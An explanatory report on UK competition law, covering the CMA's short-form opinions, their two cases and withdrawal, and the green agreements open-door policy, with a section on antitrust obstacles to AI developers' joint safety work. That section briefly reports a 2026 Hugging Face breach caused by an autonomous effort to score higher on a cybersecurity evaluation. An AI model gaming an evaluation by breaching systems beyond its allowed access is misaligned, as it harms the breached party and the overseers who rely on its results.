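# UK CMA short-form opinions and informal advice on business cooperation

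## Why businesses ask the CMA before they cooperate

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been the United Kingdom's main enforcer of competition law since April 2014, when it took over from the Office of Fair Trading (OFT). Competing companies often want to work together, for instance on a research project or a technical standard, but some of this cooperation is illegal. The CMA does not clear such agreements in advance, so companies have to judge for themselves whether their plan is lawful and bear the consequences if they are wrong. For some plans, however, the CMA is willing to give an informal view beforehand, which does not bind it.

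### The Chapter I prohibition

The main rule, in section 2 of the *Competition Act 1998*, bans agreements between businesses whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition in the UK. This ban is called the Chapter I prohibition. Suppose that the four estate agents in a small town fix prices by agreeing never to sell a house for less than 1.5% commission. Sellers can still choose among four agents, but shopping around no longer gets them a lower rate, and an agent who might have won customers by charging 1% no longer tries to. The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) includes a real example of price fixing by estate agents, which the CMA decided in December 2019. The guidance runs to more than 200 pages and covers horizontal agreements, meaning agreements between actual or potential competitors.

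The estate agents need not sign anything, because an informal understanding is enough. The ban also covers decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which businesses reach no agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. The businesses do not need to be rivals already. A company is a potential competitor if it has a real and concrete possibility of entering the market within a short time.

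Until the end of 2024 the ban covered only agreements that the parties carried out, or meant to carry out, in the UK. Since 1 January 2025 it has also covered agreements carried out elsewhere, such as a deal between two American companies in California, if they are likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK.

An agreement can restrict competition "by object" or "by effect", and the CMA has less to prove when the restriction is by object. Such a restriction is harmful by nature, so the CMA need not show that it did any harm. The estate agents' pact is a restriction by object. The CMA would have to establish what they agreed and in what setting, but not that any seller paid more. Besides price fixing, the CMA lists market sharing, bid rigging, agreements to limit output or sales, and payments to a competitor to delay the launch of a competing product.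 It also lists exchanges of competitively sensitive information, meaning information that reduces rivals' uncertainty about each other's conduct, such as future prices or launch plans.

An agreement can restrict competition by object even when it also has good aims. The CMA still cites a 2008 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on this point, which concerned a scheme by Irish beef processors to reduce overcapacity in their industry. The category of by-object restrictions is still narrow. The CMA looks at the agreement's terms, aims and economic and legal context, and the parties can argue that the agreement, in its particular circumstances, could not have harmed competition at all. They must demonstrate the benefits they rely on, and those benefits must be significant.

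Where an agreement is not harmful by nature, the CMA has to examine its effects. It compares the market as it is with the market as it would have been without the agreement, and asks whether the agreement has made, or is likely to make, price, output, quality, variety or innovation appreciably worse. The parties' market power matters a great deal, as does whether they could have done the same thing alone. For example, a group of estate agents set up a new online property portal and restricted its members' use of other portals. In 2017 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court for such disputes, held that this did not have the effect of restricting competition, because the portal could not have entered the market without it.

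### When a restriction is still lawful

An agreement that restricts competition, whether by object or by effect, is exempt from the ban if it meets all four conditions in section 9 of the Act:

- It improves production or distribution, or it promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the parties could drop and still achieve the benefit.
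- It does not give the parties the chance to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The minimum commission does not qualify for the section 9 exemption because it improves nothing. Pool Re, an arrangement through which insurers keep terrorism insurance available with the Treasury's help, is a better candidate. The CMA's *Competition law* (2026), a guide for public authorities, gives it as an example of industry cooperation that relied on the exemption.

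The parties carry the burden of proof, and the CMA expects "cogent empirical evidence" of the gains they claim. Gains that the parties keep for themselves do not count. Consumers, who include business customers as well as households, must receive enough of the benefit to make up for the harm the restriction does them. The exemption also lasts only as long as the facts support it. An agreement that was lawful when two small firms signed it can become unlawful once they dominate their market, even if its terms stay the same.

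A block exemption spares businesses some of this work. It is an order, made by the Secretary of State on the CMA's recommendation, that automatically exempts every agreement in a certain category that meets the order's criteria. Block exemptions cover joint research and development, specialisation (where one company stops making something and buys it from the other) and technology licensing, among others. A company relying on one must be able to prove that its agreement meets every criterion in the order, but does not have to argue the four conditions one by one. An order can also allow the CMA to cancel the exemption for a particular agreement that turns out not to meet those conditions.

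### How self-assessment replaced notification

Businesses could once settle the question in advance. From March 2000, a party to an agreement could notify it to the OFT and apply either for guidance on whether it was likely to break the Chapter I prohibition or for a formal decision. The party could also ask for an individual exemption, which covered only that agreement. Once a party had notified the agreement, the OFT could not fine the parties for anything they did under it while the application was pending.

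Favourable guidance or a favourable decision extended the parties' protection by making them immune from fines until the OFT withdrew the immunity by written notice. The OFT could backdate the withdrawal only if it suspected that a party had supplied incomplete, false or misleading information. After favourable guidance, it could reopen the matter only if circumstances had materially changed, if it suspected that the information behind the guidance was incomplete, false or misleading, if a party applied for a decision, or if an outsider complained. After a favourable decision, an outsider's complaint was not enough to reopen the matter.

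The government abolished this system on 1 May 2004. An agreement that meets the section 9 conditions is now exempt without any application or decision, but the parties must satisfy themselves that it does, which is known as self-assessment. The same reform added to the Act the rule that the parties bear the burden of proof.

A company that has taken careful legal advice therefore still does not know whether the CMA or a judge will agree with it. The CMA's guidance reduces this doubt, but the CMA points out that it cannot cover every scenario and that each agreement depends on its own facts. The doubt is greatest for new kinds of cooperation, where there are no past cases to compare. It can also lead a company to abandon a lawful and useful project. On its web page *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025), the CMA accepts that this may happen and asks to hear about cases where legal uncertainty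 is putting businesses off.

Businesses have good reason to be cautious. A prohibited agreement is void, so no party can enforce it in court, although the rest of a contract may survive if a judge can remove the prohibited terms. Under section 36 of the Act, the CMA can fine each business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to £1 billion for a company with annual sales of £10 billion. People and companies that suffered loss can sue for damages even if the CMA has taken no action, as its chief executive, Sarah Cardell (2026), explained in a letter to a government minister. The CMA also warns that a company may lose access to public contracts and that individuals can be disqualified from acting as company directors. A separate criminal offence covers some cartels.

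### AI developers and joint safety work

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems compete to sell similar products to the same customers. They also have a strong reason to cooperate, because they all worry, to differing degrees, about what their own models and those of their competitors might do. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have offices there.

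Joint safety work is cooperation between AI developers to reduce the risks of their models, and it comes in four main kinds. Developers can share incidents and vulnerabilities, so that when one company finds a way round a model's safeguards, the others hear of it before an attacker does. They can do joint research, for example on how to detect that a model is deceiving its users. They can adopt common tests or thresholds, such as a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and a score above which none of them will release a model without extra safeguards. Finally, they can agree to delay a release, or to slow or pause the training of new models.

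A security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates the case for the first of these. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach, in the summer of 2026, resulted from an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Other developers would have wanted the technical details, and sharing them need not involve discussing prices or launch dates.

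An agreement to delay is much harder to reconcile with competition law. Section 2 of the Act includes agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment" among its examples of prohibited conduct, and a pact to slow the development of AI would do that on purpose. Yet people in the industry increasingly asked for delay in 2026. In an essay on AI systems that might design their own successors, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause development. In June, Felstead (2026) discussed that proposal for a coordinated and verified pause and warned that antitrust law, the American term for competition law, might prevent it. By the end of July, researchers at OpenAI had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman had said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to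 give society time to adapt.

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slower development. Altman replied that he agreed, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, posted that "Dario is right". Amodei's proposal went well beyond sharing test results. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he hoped that the leading companies could establish common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments.

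Amodei also saw the legal difficulty and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without the discussions themselves being an offence. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted governments only to permit the discussions, not to join them. Altman thought OpenAI could proceed with safety work without waiting for an exemption. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the United States, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one.

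The request itself warrants caution, because a rule that freezes everyone's progress benefits whoever is ahead when it starts, a pattern competition authorities know from other industries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and that Trump administration officials dismissed it as an attempt to keep competitors out.

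The CMA cannot grant a waiver. Constantin makes the same point about the European Union, which abolished its individual exemptions in 2004, the same year Britain ended notification. The nearest British equivalent to a waiver is a public policy exclusion order, which lets the Secretary of State suspend the Chapter I prohibition for certain agreements. Ministers have mostly used these orders in emergencies such as the coronavirus pandemic, usually for a limited time. An AI developer in Britain that wants reassurance before it talks to a rival can therefore rely only on its own lawyers and whatever informal advice the CMA will give.

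A business planning an environmental agreement can ask for informal guidance under the CMA's open-door policy, which dates from October 2023 and which Cardell said in January 2026 was still operating. Businesses with other kinds of project, including AI developers, can write to the CMA under the looser invitation in *Collaborating with other businesses*, published in August 2025, but the CMA has said it is unlikely to be able to act in every case. The CMA withdrew the short-form opinion, a published but non-binding view on a proposed agreement, on 15 June 2021.

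## How short-form opinions worked and why they ended

The OFT introduced the short-form opinion in April 2010 to restore some of the reassurance businesses had lost when notification ended in 2004. It could already publish opinions on difficult questions of competition law, but in six years it had published only one, a long and very detailed document on newspaper and magazine distribution. In March 2010 its chairman, Philip Collins, said businesses had complained that legal uncertainty was making them abandon joint work that might have been beneficial. The OFT therefore decided to try shorter, quicker opinions. Arnold & Porter's *Shorter Process and Fair Process* (2010), a law firm's briefing for clients, predicted that the procedure would be popular and probably become permanent. Over the next eleven years the OFT issued two short-form opinions and the CMA issued none before ending the procedure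 in June 2021.

The OFT did not want to bring notification back. It planned to take only a limited number of cases a year, and it described its opinions as help with self-assessment. The CMA kept both features when it replaced the OFT. In *Guidance on the CMA's approach to Short-form Opinions*, the CMA (2014) explained that it limited numbers to preserve self-assessment. A short-form opinion answered specific questions from the parties without reaching a definitive conclusion on whether their agreement was lawful. It did not bind the CMA, which undertook only to have regard to it if the same issue came up again.

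### Which agreements qualified

Under the 2014 guidance, the parties to an agreement, their advisers and government departments could all make a request. The CMA would consider it only if it passed these tests:

- The agreement had to be prospective. The parties had to be seriously contemplating it, but they could not have entered into it already, and they had to hold off until they had received the opinion and used it in their own assessment.
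- The agreement had to raise a novel or unresolved question about the Chapter I prohibition, or about the equivalent EU rule that then applied in the UK, and the answer had to be of use to a wider audience.
- The agreement needed a material link to the UK.
- The parties had to be willing to discuss their plan with the CMA beforehand, to provide a joint statement of facts, and to let the CMA publish non-confidential versions of both the statement and the opinion.

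To decide whether a question was novel, the CMA checked whether UK or EU case law, or decisions or guidance from the OFT, the CMA or the European Commission, already answered it. For example, two breweries that wanted to share delivery lorries could not get an opinion if existing guidance covered their plan. They had a better chance if a precedent existed but it was unclear how it applied to their facts.

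The CMA also would not give an opinion if the European Commission or an EU court was already considering a similar issue. The same applied if the agreement itself was before a court or competition authority in an EU country, or if another authority was considering a request for an opinion on it.

### From first enquiry to published opinion

The parties first approached the CMA informally, through a dedicated email address. The CMA expected them to say who they were, which markets the agreement would affect and why they wanted it. They also had to describe its likely effect on competition, explain how it met each of the tests and outline their questions for the CMA. A business therefore had to do much of its legal and economic analysis before it knew whether the CMA would take the case.

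The CMA then held "pre-request discussions" with the parties to identify the main factual, legal and economic issues and settle what data and evidence the CMA would need. If the plan concerned a regulated industry, such as energy, water or the railways, the CMA notified the regulator.

During these discussions the CMA also decided whether to give the request priority. Even when a plan raised a novel question of wide interest, the CMA could refuse the request if it judged that writing the opinion was not a good use of its resources. It promised to tell the parties about a refusal as soon as practicable, but it set no time limit for the discussions, which continued until it had enough information to work with.

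If the CMA wanted to go ahead, it invited the parties to make a formal request by submitting a signed joint statement of facts, which had no set form. If the statement contained confidential information, the parties also had to supply a version without it and explain in writing why each item deserved protection, because the CMA did not accept blanket claims of confidentiality. The CMA aimed to issue the opinion within two to three months of the formal request, not counting the earlier discussions.

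A senior CMA official prepared the opinion. The official could ask the parties further questions, or ask a regulator or government body to help clarify how the market worked. If a novel issue emerged that the parties had not raised, the CMA would try to include brief guidance on that too.

The CMA also told the parties if part of their plan raised concerns, and discussed how they might change it. A minor amendment could be enough. This feedback was probably the most useful part of the procedure for the businesses, since they could correct an agreement before acting on it. Before issuing the opinion, the official had to consult the CMA's Case and Policy Committee.

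The CMA gave the parties advance notice of publication and an embargoed copy of the press release, then put a non-confidential version of the opinion on its website. If publication would be the first public news of the agreement, the CMA considered whether to treat the opinion as market-sensitive, meaning that it might affect share prices.

The CMA did not check the facts at any stage. It assumed that the joint statement was accurate, complete and not misleading, and warned the parties that the opinion would be less useful to them if it was not. For example, if two wholesalers had said they supplied 10% of a market when the true figure was 40%, the CMA would have based its opinion on the 10% figure, and the wholesalers could not have relied on it much.

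Asking also carried some risk. If an enquiry raised a novel issue, the CMA reserved the right to use it as the basis for general guidance, or for an investigation if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The Enterprise Act 2002 restricted what the CMA could disclose to others, but the CMA did not promise to disregard what the parties had told it. The risk was small for companies that had only a plan, but greater for those that had already exchanged competitively sensitive information while preparing it, because the exchange could itself be illegal.

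### Makro and Palmer & Harvey

The OFT gave its first short-form opinion on 27 April 2010, the day Competition Law Blog published *OFT's first competition advice* (2010). It went to two grocery wholesalers, Makro Self-Service and Palmer & Harvey. Makro belonged to the German group Metro and was strong in catering, while Palmer & Harvey mainly supplied shops. Their combined UK turnover was £5 billion, according to the trade magazine Convenience Store. The two companies shared many suppliers and wanted to negotiate jointly with them for better prices.

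Joint purchasing can harm competition because it gives rivals similar costs and a reason to be in regular contact, which may make it easier for them to stop competing on the prices they charge. In its press release, *OFT issues competition advice under new process*, the OFT said it thought this unlikely for Makro and Palmer & Harvey. It said the two would have more contact but would not have the power to raise prices or reduce supply to their customers, who were food retailers, caterers and hospitality businesses. Cheaper supplies might even lead them to compete harder on price, which would benefit consumers.

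The OFT's one concern was that certain exchanges of information between the two companies could reduce competition. On its advice, they agreed to share only general, aggregated data, from which neither could work out anything specific or sensitive about the other. For example, a combined figure for last year's soft drink purchases reveals far less than a list of what each company will order next month.

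The OFT relied on facts agreed between the two companies and did no market testing. The opinion ran to 17 pages and was favourable to the plan, with careful caveats, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Two Years of OFT Short-Form Opinions*, a commentary from early 2012. The OFT hoped the opinion would be useful to other companies considering joint purchasing, in the grocery trade or elsewhere.

Makro and Palmer & Harvey went ahead and set up a buying alliance called PalMak, in which a team of specialists from both companies negotiated with manufacturers. TheBusinessDesk's *Makro partners up to form joint buying group* accurately described the alliance as following guidance from the OFT. Convenience Store, however, wrote that the OFT had "approved" it, and The Grocer's *P&H and Makro cosy up to create PalMak* reported that the OFT had given it the green light. Both reports overstated the OFT's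 role, because it had offered only a non-binding view. The mistake suggests that a favourable opinion could do more for a company's public standing than for its legal position. The Grocer also reported that some in the trade were unhappy, with wholesalers warning that closer scrutiny of other buying groups could follow.

Both companies soon had new ties. The wholesaler Booker bought Makro on 4 July 2012, according to an OFT merger case. The following year Palmer & Harvey was involved in another joint buying company, with Costcutter, which supplied around 1,600 convenience stores. The OFT dealt with that arrangement under the merger rules rather than through a short-form opinion, in *Completed acquisition by Costcutter Supermarkets Group of the Symbol Group Business* (2013).

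### Farmers, landowners and broadband cables

The only other short-form opinion, dated 23 August 2012, concerned wayleaves. A wayleave is a landowner's permission to run cables or similar equipment across their land, usually in return for a fee. The National Farmers' Union (NFU) and the Country Land and Business Association (CLA) wanted to recommend a standard rate for broadband cables to their members.

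The aim was to speed up rural broadband. Each project could involve separate negotiations with many landowners, and the OFT accepted that these had contributed to delays. The Register's *OFT makes special exemption for bumpkins' wayleave charges* reported that the recommended rate would be below what landowners were charging commercially. The two associations might instead urge members to waive the fee in return for something else, such as their own broadband connection.

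Legally, the plan partly resembled the estate agents' minimum commission. Landowners along a possible cable route all sell the same thing, access, and their associations would be telling them what to charge for it. The OFT had warned farmers about such arrangements less than a year earlier. *How competition law applies to co-operation between farming businesses* (OFT, 2011) includes price fixing on a "black list" of practices that would almost certainly break the law.

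The OFT likewise began by saying that a trade association that recommends fixed prices to its members is likely to restrict competition and break the law. But on the information it had, it thought this recommendation could qualify for the section 9 exemption, mainly because faster broadband for people in rural areas could outweigh the loss of competition between landowners.

The OFT no longer had the power to grant exemptions and had not granted one here, despite The Register's headline. Reed Smith's *Short-form opinion on rural broadband wayleave rates*, another law firm briefing, stressed that the NFU and CLA still had to consider carefully whether their recommendation met the conditions. The two associations welcomed the opinion in a joint statement but said they needed to read it in detail and assess the legal implications before commenting further.

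By January 2013 they had agreed a package of rates and terms, according to ISPreview's *CLA and NFU Reach Wayleave Deal to Boost Broadband* (2013). The rate for cable or duct was 25p per metre per year, or a single payment of £3.75 per metre. The rate for each cabinet or joint box was £30 per year, or a single payment of £450. A farmer with 400 metres of cable and one cabinet would therefore receive £130 a year, or a single payment of £1,950. Out-Law's *Government backs new 'wayleaves' package* reported that the communications minister, Ed Vaizey, said the package would make rural broadband cheaper and quicker to build.

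The rates were only advisory. In Farmers Weekly's *Wayleave rates agreed to smooth broadband projects*, Charles Trotman of the CLA pointed out that a landowner could ask for more or accept less. This leaves more room for competition than a compulsory rate would. But the OFT's concern was about recommended prices, so the associations still needed the exemption.

The arrangement lasted. The CLA's *A Rural Fixed Line Network Access Framework* (2018) contains revised rates for broadband companies other than Openreach, BT's network arm. These rates are still advisory and are 4% higher than in 2013. *Country Land and Business Association and National Farmers Union wayleave* (2023), a government web page, describes the agreement as widely used, although the government does not endorse its fees.

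### Seven years without an opinion

The CMA continued the procedure as a trial, but in April 2014 it extended short-form opinions to vertical agreements, which are between businesses at different levels of the supply chain, such as a manufacturer and a shop. The OFT had given opinions only on horizontal agreements, a restriction Wolters Kluwer had criticised two years earlier. Distribution agreements are much more common than agreements between competitors, and new EU guidelines had left businesses with questions about them, such as how far a manufacturer could restrict internet sales.

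The CMA set no end date for the trial. It said it would review whether the procedure was achieving its objectives and using resources efficiently, and might then make the procedure permanent, change it or withdraw it.

The trial produced no opinions in seven years, and on 15 June 2021 the CMA ended it and withdrew the guidance. In its withdrawal notice, the CMA said that it had received no applications that met its criteria and that it wanted to devote its resources to its priorities after Brexit and the pandemic. The trial is unlikely to have taken up much staff time without any opinions to write, so the CMA probably wanted mainly to avoid taking on such work in future. The CMA also said that it might still give non-binding views on novel questions by other means.

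### Why there were so few opinions

The best-documented explanation is that the entry tests were too strict. In May 2011, a year after the Makro opinion, the OFT's chief executive, John Fingleton, said that there had been "some approaches" but that his staff were still waiting for a suitable second application. In 2021, the CMA said that no application had met its criteria, which also supports this explanation.

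Experience in the EU also fits this explanation. The European Commission had offered "guidance letters" on novel questions of competition law since 2004, and Arnold & Porter suggested in 2010 that the absence of any letters might reflect the Commission's high threshold for issuing them. The Commission still had not issued one by early 2012.

The extension to vertical agreements partly tested whether the restriction to horizontal agreements had been the main obstacle. If it had been, lifting it should have produced at least a few suitable applications, but it produced none. Either other requirements must have mattered more, or few businesses wanted an opinion in the first place. Of those requirements, novelty is the most likely obstacle, because it ruled out businesses with an ordinary question even if the answer would have been very useful to them.

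The records do not show how many businesses were interested. Fingleton gave no number in 2011, and neither did the CMA when it closed the trial. The CMA's statement would be true whether it had turned away many applicants or received none. It is also unclear what the CMA counted as an application, since a business could make a formal request only after the CMA had invited one. The effects of strict tests and weak demand are hard to separate, because a lawyer who can see that a client will fail the tests is unlikely to advise applying.

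The OFT created the procedure in response to the complaints from business that Collins had described, which is some evidence that demand existed, at least in 2010. But applying for an opinion took more time and effort than complaining about uncertainty.

Businesses may also not have known about the procedure, although the OFT publicised it. The OFT recommended short-form opinions in its November 2011 guide for farming businesses, and the NFU and CLA made their formal request the following July. It also told public bodies that they could approach it when there was genuine uncertainty. Law firms wrote to their clients about the procedure, and in 2012 Reed Smith called it useful and under-used.

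Publicity may have deterred some applicants. Arnold & Porter had expected the procedure to appeal to businesses that did not need confidentiality, and Wolters Kluwer suggested that others might fear giving suppliers and competitors advance notice of their plans. Neither gave an example of a company that stayed away for this reason. The two successful applications are consistent with the idea, because neither plan could have stayed secret for long. Makro and Palmer & Harvey were going to negotiate jointly with their suppliers, and the NFU and CLA had to tell thousands of members what rate to charge. A company with an unannounced product would have had much more to lose from publicity, even though the CMA allowed applicants to remove confidential details.

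Reed Smith reported that some businesses and their advisers found the process too slow, but pointed out that the OFT had produced the wayleave opinion only 34 days after the formal request, well within the target of two to three months. That figure leaves out any earlier discussions with the OFT, so the whole process may have taken longer. ISPreview reported that the NFU and CLA had originally meant to launch their package before the end of 2011, more than a year before they did so. The NFU had raised concerns about competition law, but how much of the delay came from these is unknown. The parties were not allowed to go ahead before they had the opinion, which would have made any delay a bigger problem for a company in a hurry.

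There is even less evidence on cost. The CMA's guidance does not mention a fee, so the main expense would have been lawyers, economists and managers' time. Businesses needed much of the same analysis for their self-assessment anyway, and Reed Smith argued that the cost of checking an agreement beforehand was small compared with the possible fines. Cost may have put off smaller businesses, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

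Another possible reason is that the opinions had limited legal value. Unlike favourable guidance under the notification system, a short-form opinion gave businesses no immunity from fines. It did not bind the courts, and its reliability depended on the facts behind it. Wolters Kluwer suggested that a company might have a better chance of defending an agreement afterwards than of persuading the OFT in advance. Asking for an opinion was also risky, because a company that proceeded after an unfavourable one would have found it hard to claim that it had not seen the problem.

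Despite these drawbacks, both pairs of applicants evidently thought the OFT's opinion was worth having. Makro and Palmer & Harvey changed their plan to satisfy the OFT and then launched their alliance. The NFU and CLA published their rates less than five months after receiving an only cautiously favourable view. However, businesses that did not think an opinion was worth having would not appear in the record.

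The authorities may not have been very keen to issue opinions. Wolters Kluwer wondered whether the OFT's staff were too busy with more pressing work, and noted that the OFT was still praising short-form opinions in its draft plan for 2012/13 when it had issued only one. The explanation about workload was a guess, but the CMA's decision in 2021 to put its resources elsewhere makes it more believable for the procedure's final years.

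## Requesting informal guidance on an environmental agreement

When the CMA ended short-form opinions in 2021, it said it might still give non-binding views in other ways. In October 2023 it set up a procedure for giving them, but only for agreements meant to help the environment. Businesses and others had complained that they could not easily judge whether such an agreement would qualify for the section 9 exemption. The CMA accepted in its advice to the government, *Environmental sustainability and the UK competition and consumer regimes*, that this uncertainty could have a "chilling effect" on useful cooperation, and promised guidance.

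The CMA consulted on a draft of its Green Agreements Guidance in February 2023 and published the final version on 12 October. Most of the document explains how the Chapter I prohibition applies to green agreements. The last section sets out the open-door policy, under which a business that is still unsure can ask the CMA for informal guidance on its own plan.

### Which agreements the policy covers

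The open-door policy covers environmental sustainability agreements, which are agreements between actual or potential competitors that aim to reduce the harm economic activity does to the environment or to help the move to a sustainable economy. Pinsent Masons' *CMA guidance to help businesses collaborate on environmental sustainability* gives cleaner air or water, conserving biodiversity and the sustainable use of raw materials as examples of suitable aims. According to Freshfields' *Antitrust & ESG* (2023), agreements with wider social aims, such as better working conditions, get neither the open-door policy nor the protection from fines that comes with it. Joint safety work by AI developers is also excluded because it is not environmental.

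Many green agreements do not need the CMA's attention. The CMA's *Green agreements guidance*, a summary of the full document, lists several that are unlikely to break the law. For instance, companies can agree to stop using single-use plastic in their own offices, run a joint awareness campaign or set a non-binding target for their industry. An agreement that covers less than 10% of the market is also low-risk, provided it is not meant to restrict competition, for example by fixing prices.

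At the other extreme, an environmental aim does not excuse a cartel. Competitors who agree on the price of a recyclable bottle are still fixing prices, and an agreement not to exceed a shared environmental standard limits innovation. The open-door policy is mainly useful for agreements between these extremes, where the guidance does not cover an issue or it is unclear how the guidance applies.

### Making a request

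Suppose three parcel delivery companies want to replace their diesel vans with electric ones by an agreed date. Electric vans cost more, so none wants to switch first and lose customers to the others. The CMA gives this kind of agreement as an example.

The companies would normally make the request themselves, but a trade association, a non-governmental organisation or another representative could do it for them. This is useful when an agreement has many parties or when the representative has coordinated the plan. The CMA may still ask the companies for more information.

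Businesses should ask for informal guidance early, while they are still developing the agreement, and must do so before entering into it. The CMA expects them to have made their own initial assessment using its published guidance. If they are not sure whether the CMA would consider their plan, they can ask for an initial discussion before submitting a request, and the CMA may agree to comment on a draft.

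The CMA's *How to request informal guidance on environmental sustainability agreements* (2024) provides a submission guide and an email address for requests. Nobody has to use the guide, but it shows what the CMA wants to know. In the first two of its five parts, the delivery companies would:

- give their contact details, any deadline they face and a note of what is confidential;
- describe the agreement, including how long it will last, what area it covers and when they mean to start;
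- explain how their market works, what customers care about when choosing a delivery company, how companies set prices and how hard it is for a newcomer to enter;
- give rough market shares, if they have them;
- explain what environmental problem they want to address, what they have already tried and how much progress they would expect without the agreement;
- report any approach to another competition authority, and any investigation or court case involving a related agreement.

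The third part is their competition assessment. They must consider whether the plan could involve price fixing, sharing out customers, or limits on output, quality or innovation, and who might lose from it. If they think it could restrict competition, they should also go through the four conditions for exemption, which may speed up the CMA's response. The fourth part is for their questions to the CMA, and the fifth is for anything else, such as slides or supporting documents. The CMA suggests that businesses without lawyers try the Competition Pro Bono Scheme, which offers a free first consultation.

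The question about progress without the agreement is particularly important because the CMA compares an agreement with what would probably have happened anyway. Mayer Brown's *The CMA's Open-Door Policy on Green Agreements* (2024) advises applicants to concentrate on the additional benefits. If the delivery companies would each have bought electric vans by 2032 and the agreement brings the purchases forward to 2029, they can claim three years of lower emissions but not the whole benefit of switching.

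### How the CMA examines a request and responds

The CMA can decline a request. If it accepts one, it carries out a "light-touch" review, proportionate to the size, complexity and likely impact of the agreement. It relies on public information and what the applicants provide. It also consults the regulator if the agreement concerns a regulated industry.

There is no fixed timetable. Applicants can say when they need an answer, but the CMA warns that it may not be able to meet that date, depending partly on how complicated the request is. If it cannot, it promises to discuss this with them.

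The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) set out several possible responses. The most favourable was reassurance that the agreement raised no competition law issue or met the conditions for exemption. The CMA could also point out concerns, risks and possible solutions, or agree changes that the parties would have to make before putting the plan into practice. For example, it might accept the delivery companies' switching date but tell them to drop a clause setting a common "green surcharge".

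The CMA can also respond favourably but ask to be contacted again if problems arise. Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers* explains that the CMA did not expect to take enforcement action over the environmental charity's proposal, but wanted to hear again if suppliers raised significant concerns.

The CMA normally publishes a summary of the agreement with its assessment of the risks and solutions, so that other businesses can use it. It consults the applicants about confidentiality first. They can ask it to remove details, delay publication or not publish, but Freshfields notes they need credible reasons.

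### Protection from fines

The CMA does not expect to take enforcement action against an agreement that clearly corresponds to the principles in the guidance, even if the business has not contacted the CMA. But the business then has to judge for itself whether its agreement meets that standard.

When a business has used the open-door policy, the CMA does not expect to take enforcement action if it raised no concerns about the agreement, or if the parties dealt with the concerns it raised. The CMA may later decide to investigate further, and may conclude that the agreement breaks the Chapter I prohibition, but it will not then fine the parties or seek to disqualify their directors.

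The CMA softened the first of these commitments after consultation. In the draft it said that it "will not" take enforcement action against agreements that clearly matched the guidance, whereas in the final version it "does not expect to". It did not soften the promise about fines. The delivery companies could therefore have to abandon their agreement if it turned out to be unlawful, but the CMA would not fine them for having tried it.

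The companies would lose this protection if they had withheld information that would have made a material difference to the CMA's assessment, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023). An undisclosed plan to stop competing for each other's business customers would clearly meet that test, but the colour of the new vans would not.

The CMA uses stricter wording in the submission guide, where it warns applicants that they will lose the protection if they withhold information that "could be relevant" to its assessment. This covers much more than information that would have changed the result. The CMA refers back to the guidance at this point, so it probably did not intend a new rule. Still, applicants have little to gain by relying on the narrower wording and should disclose anything that might matter.

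The protection can also end because the facts change. The parties must keep their agreement under review and reassess it if the basis for the CMA's response no longer applies. *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (Dolmans, Holland and colleagues, 2023) gives a material change in market structure as an example. If the three delivery companies had a quarter of the market when they asked for guidance, but most of it after two rivals closed, they could no longer rely on the old response. They might have to change the agreement, and Pinsent Masons warns that the CMA may withdraw its promise not to fine them if they don't.

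The promise binds only the CMA. Foreign authorities can still impose fines and customers can still sue for damages, although the CMA has said it may seek to intervene in private claims about agreements on which it gave informal guidance.

### The fair-share rule for climate change agreements

The section 9 exemption requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, and the CMA applies this condition more generously to climate change agreements than to other environmental agreements. Climate change agreements help combat climate change, typically by reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

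Ordinarily, the benefits to consumers who buy the products an agreement affects must make up for the harm to them, and benefits to other people do not count. Benefits in a related market also count if its customers are substantially the same, such as passengers who use two connecting air routes. Customers can also benefit indirectly, if they value what the agreement does for others. For example, people may be willing to pay more for furniture because they do not want to contribute to deforestation. The parties need evidence of this, such as a consumer survey.

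For a climate change agreement, the CMA counts the climate benefits to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product.

Suppose the delivery companies' agreement adds a total of £10 million a year to delivery prices, and the reduction in emissions is worth £30 million a year to UK consumers as a whole. The companies' customers make up a fifth of UK consumers, and all consumers benefit equally. Under the ordinary rule, only the customers' £6 million share of the benefit counts, which is less than the extra £10 million they pay, so the agreement fails the condition. Under the climate rule, the whole £30 million counts, so the agreement passes.

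The CMA uses the term "mixed agreements" for those with both climate benefits and other environmental benefits. It applies the climate rule to the climate benefits and the ordinary rule to the rest, then adds the two. Suppose the reduction in emissions were worth only £8 million, but the electric vans also made the air cleaner, which was worth £15 million to UK consumers as a whole. The £8 million would count in full, but only a fifth of the £15 million, or £3 million, would count. The total of £11 million would narrowly outweigh the £10 million in higher prices.

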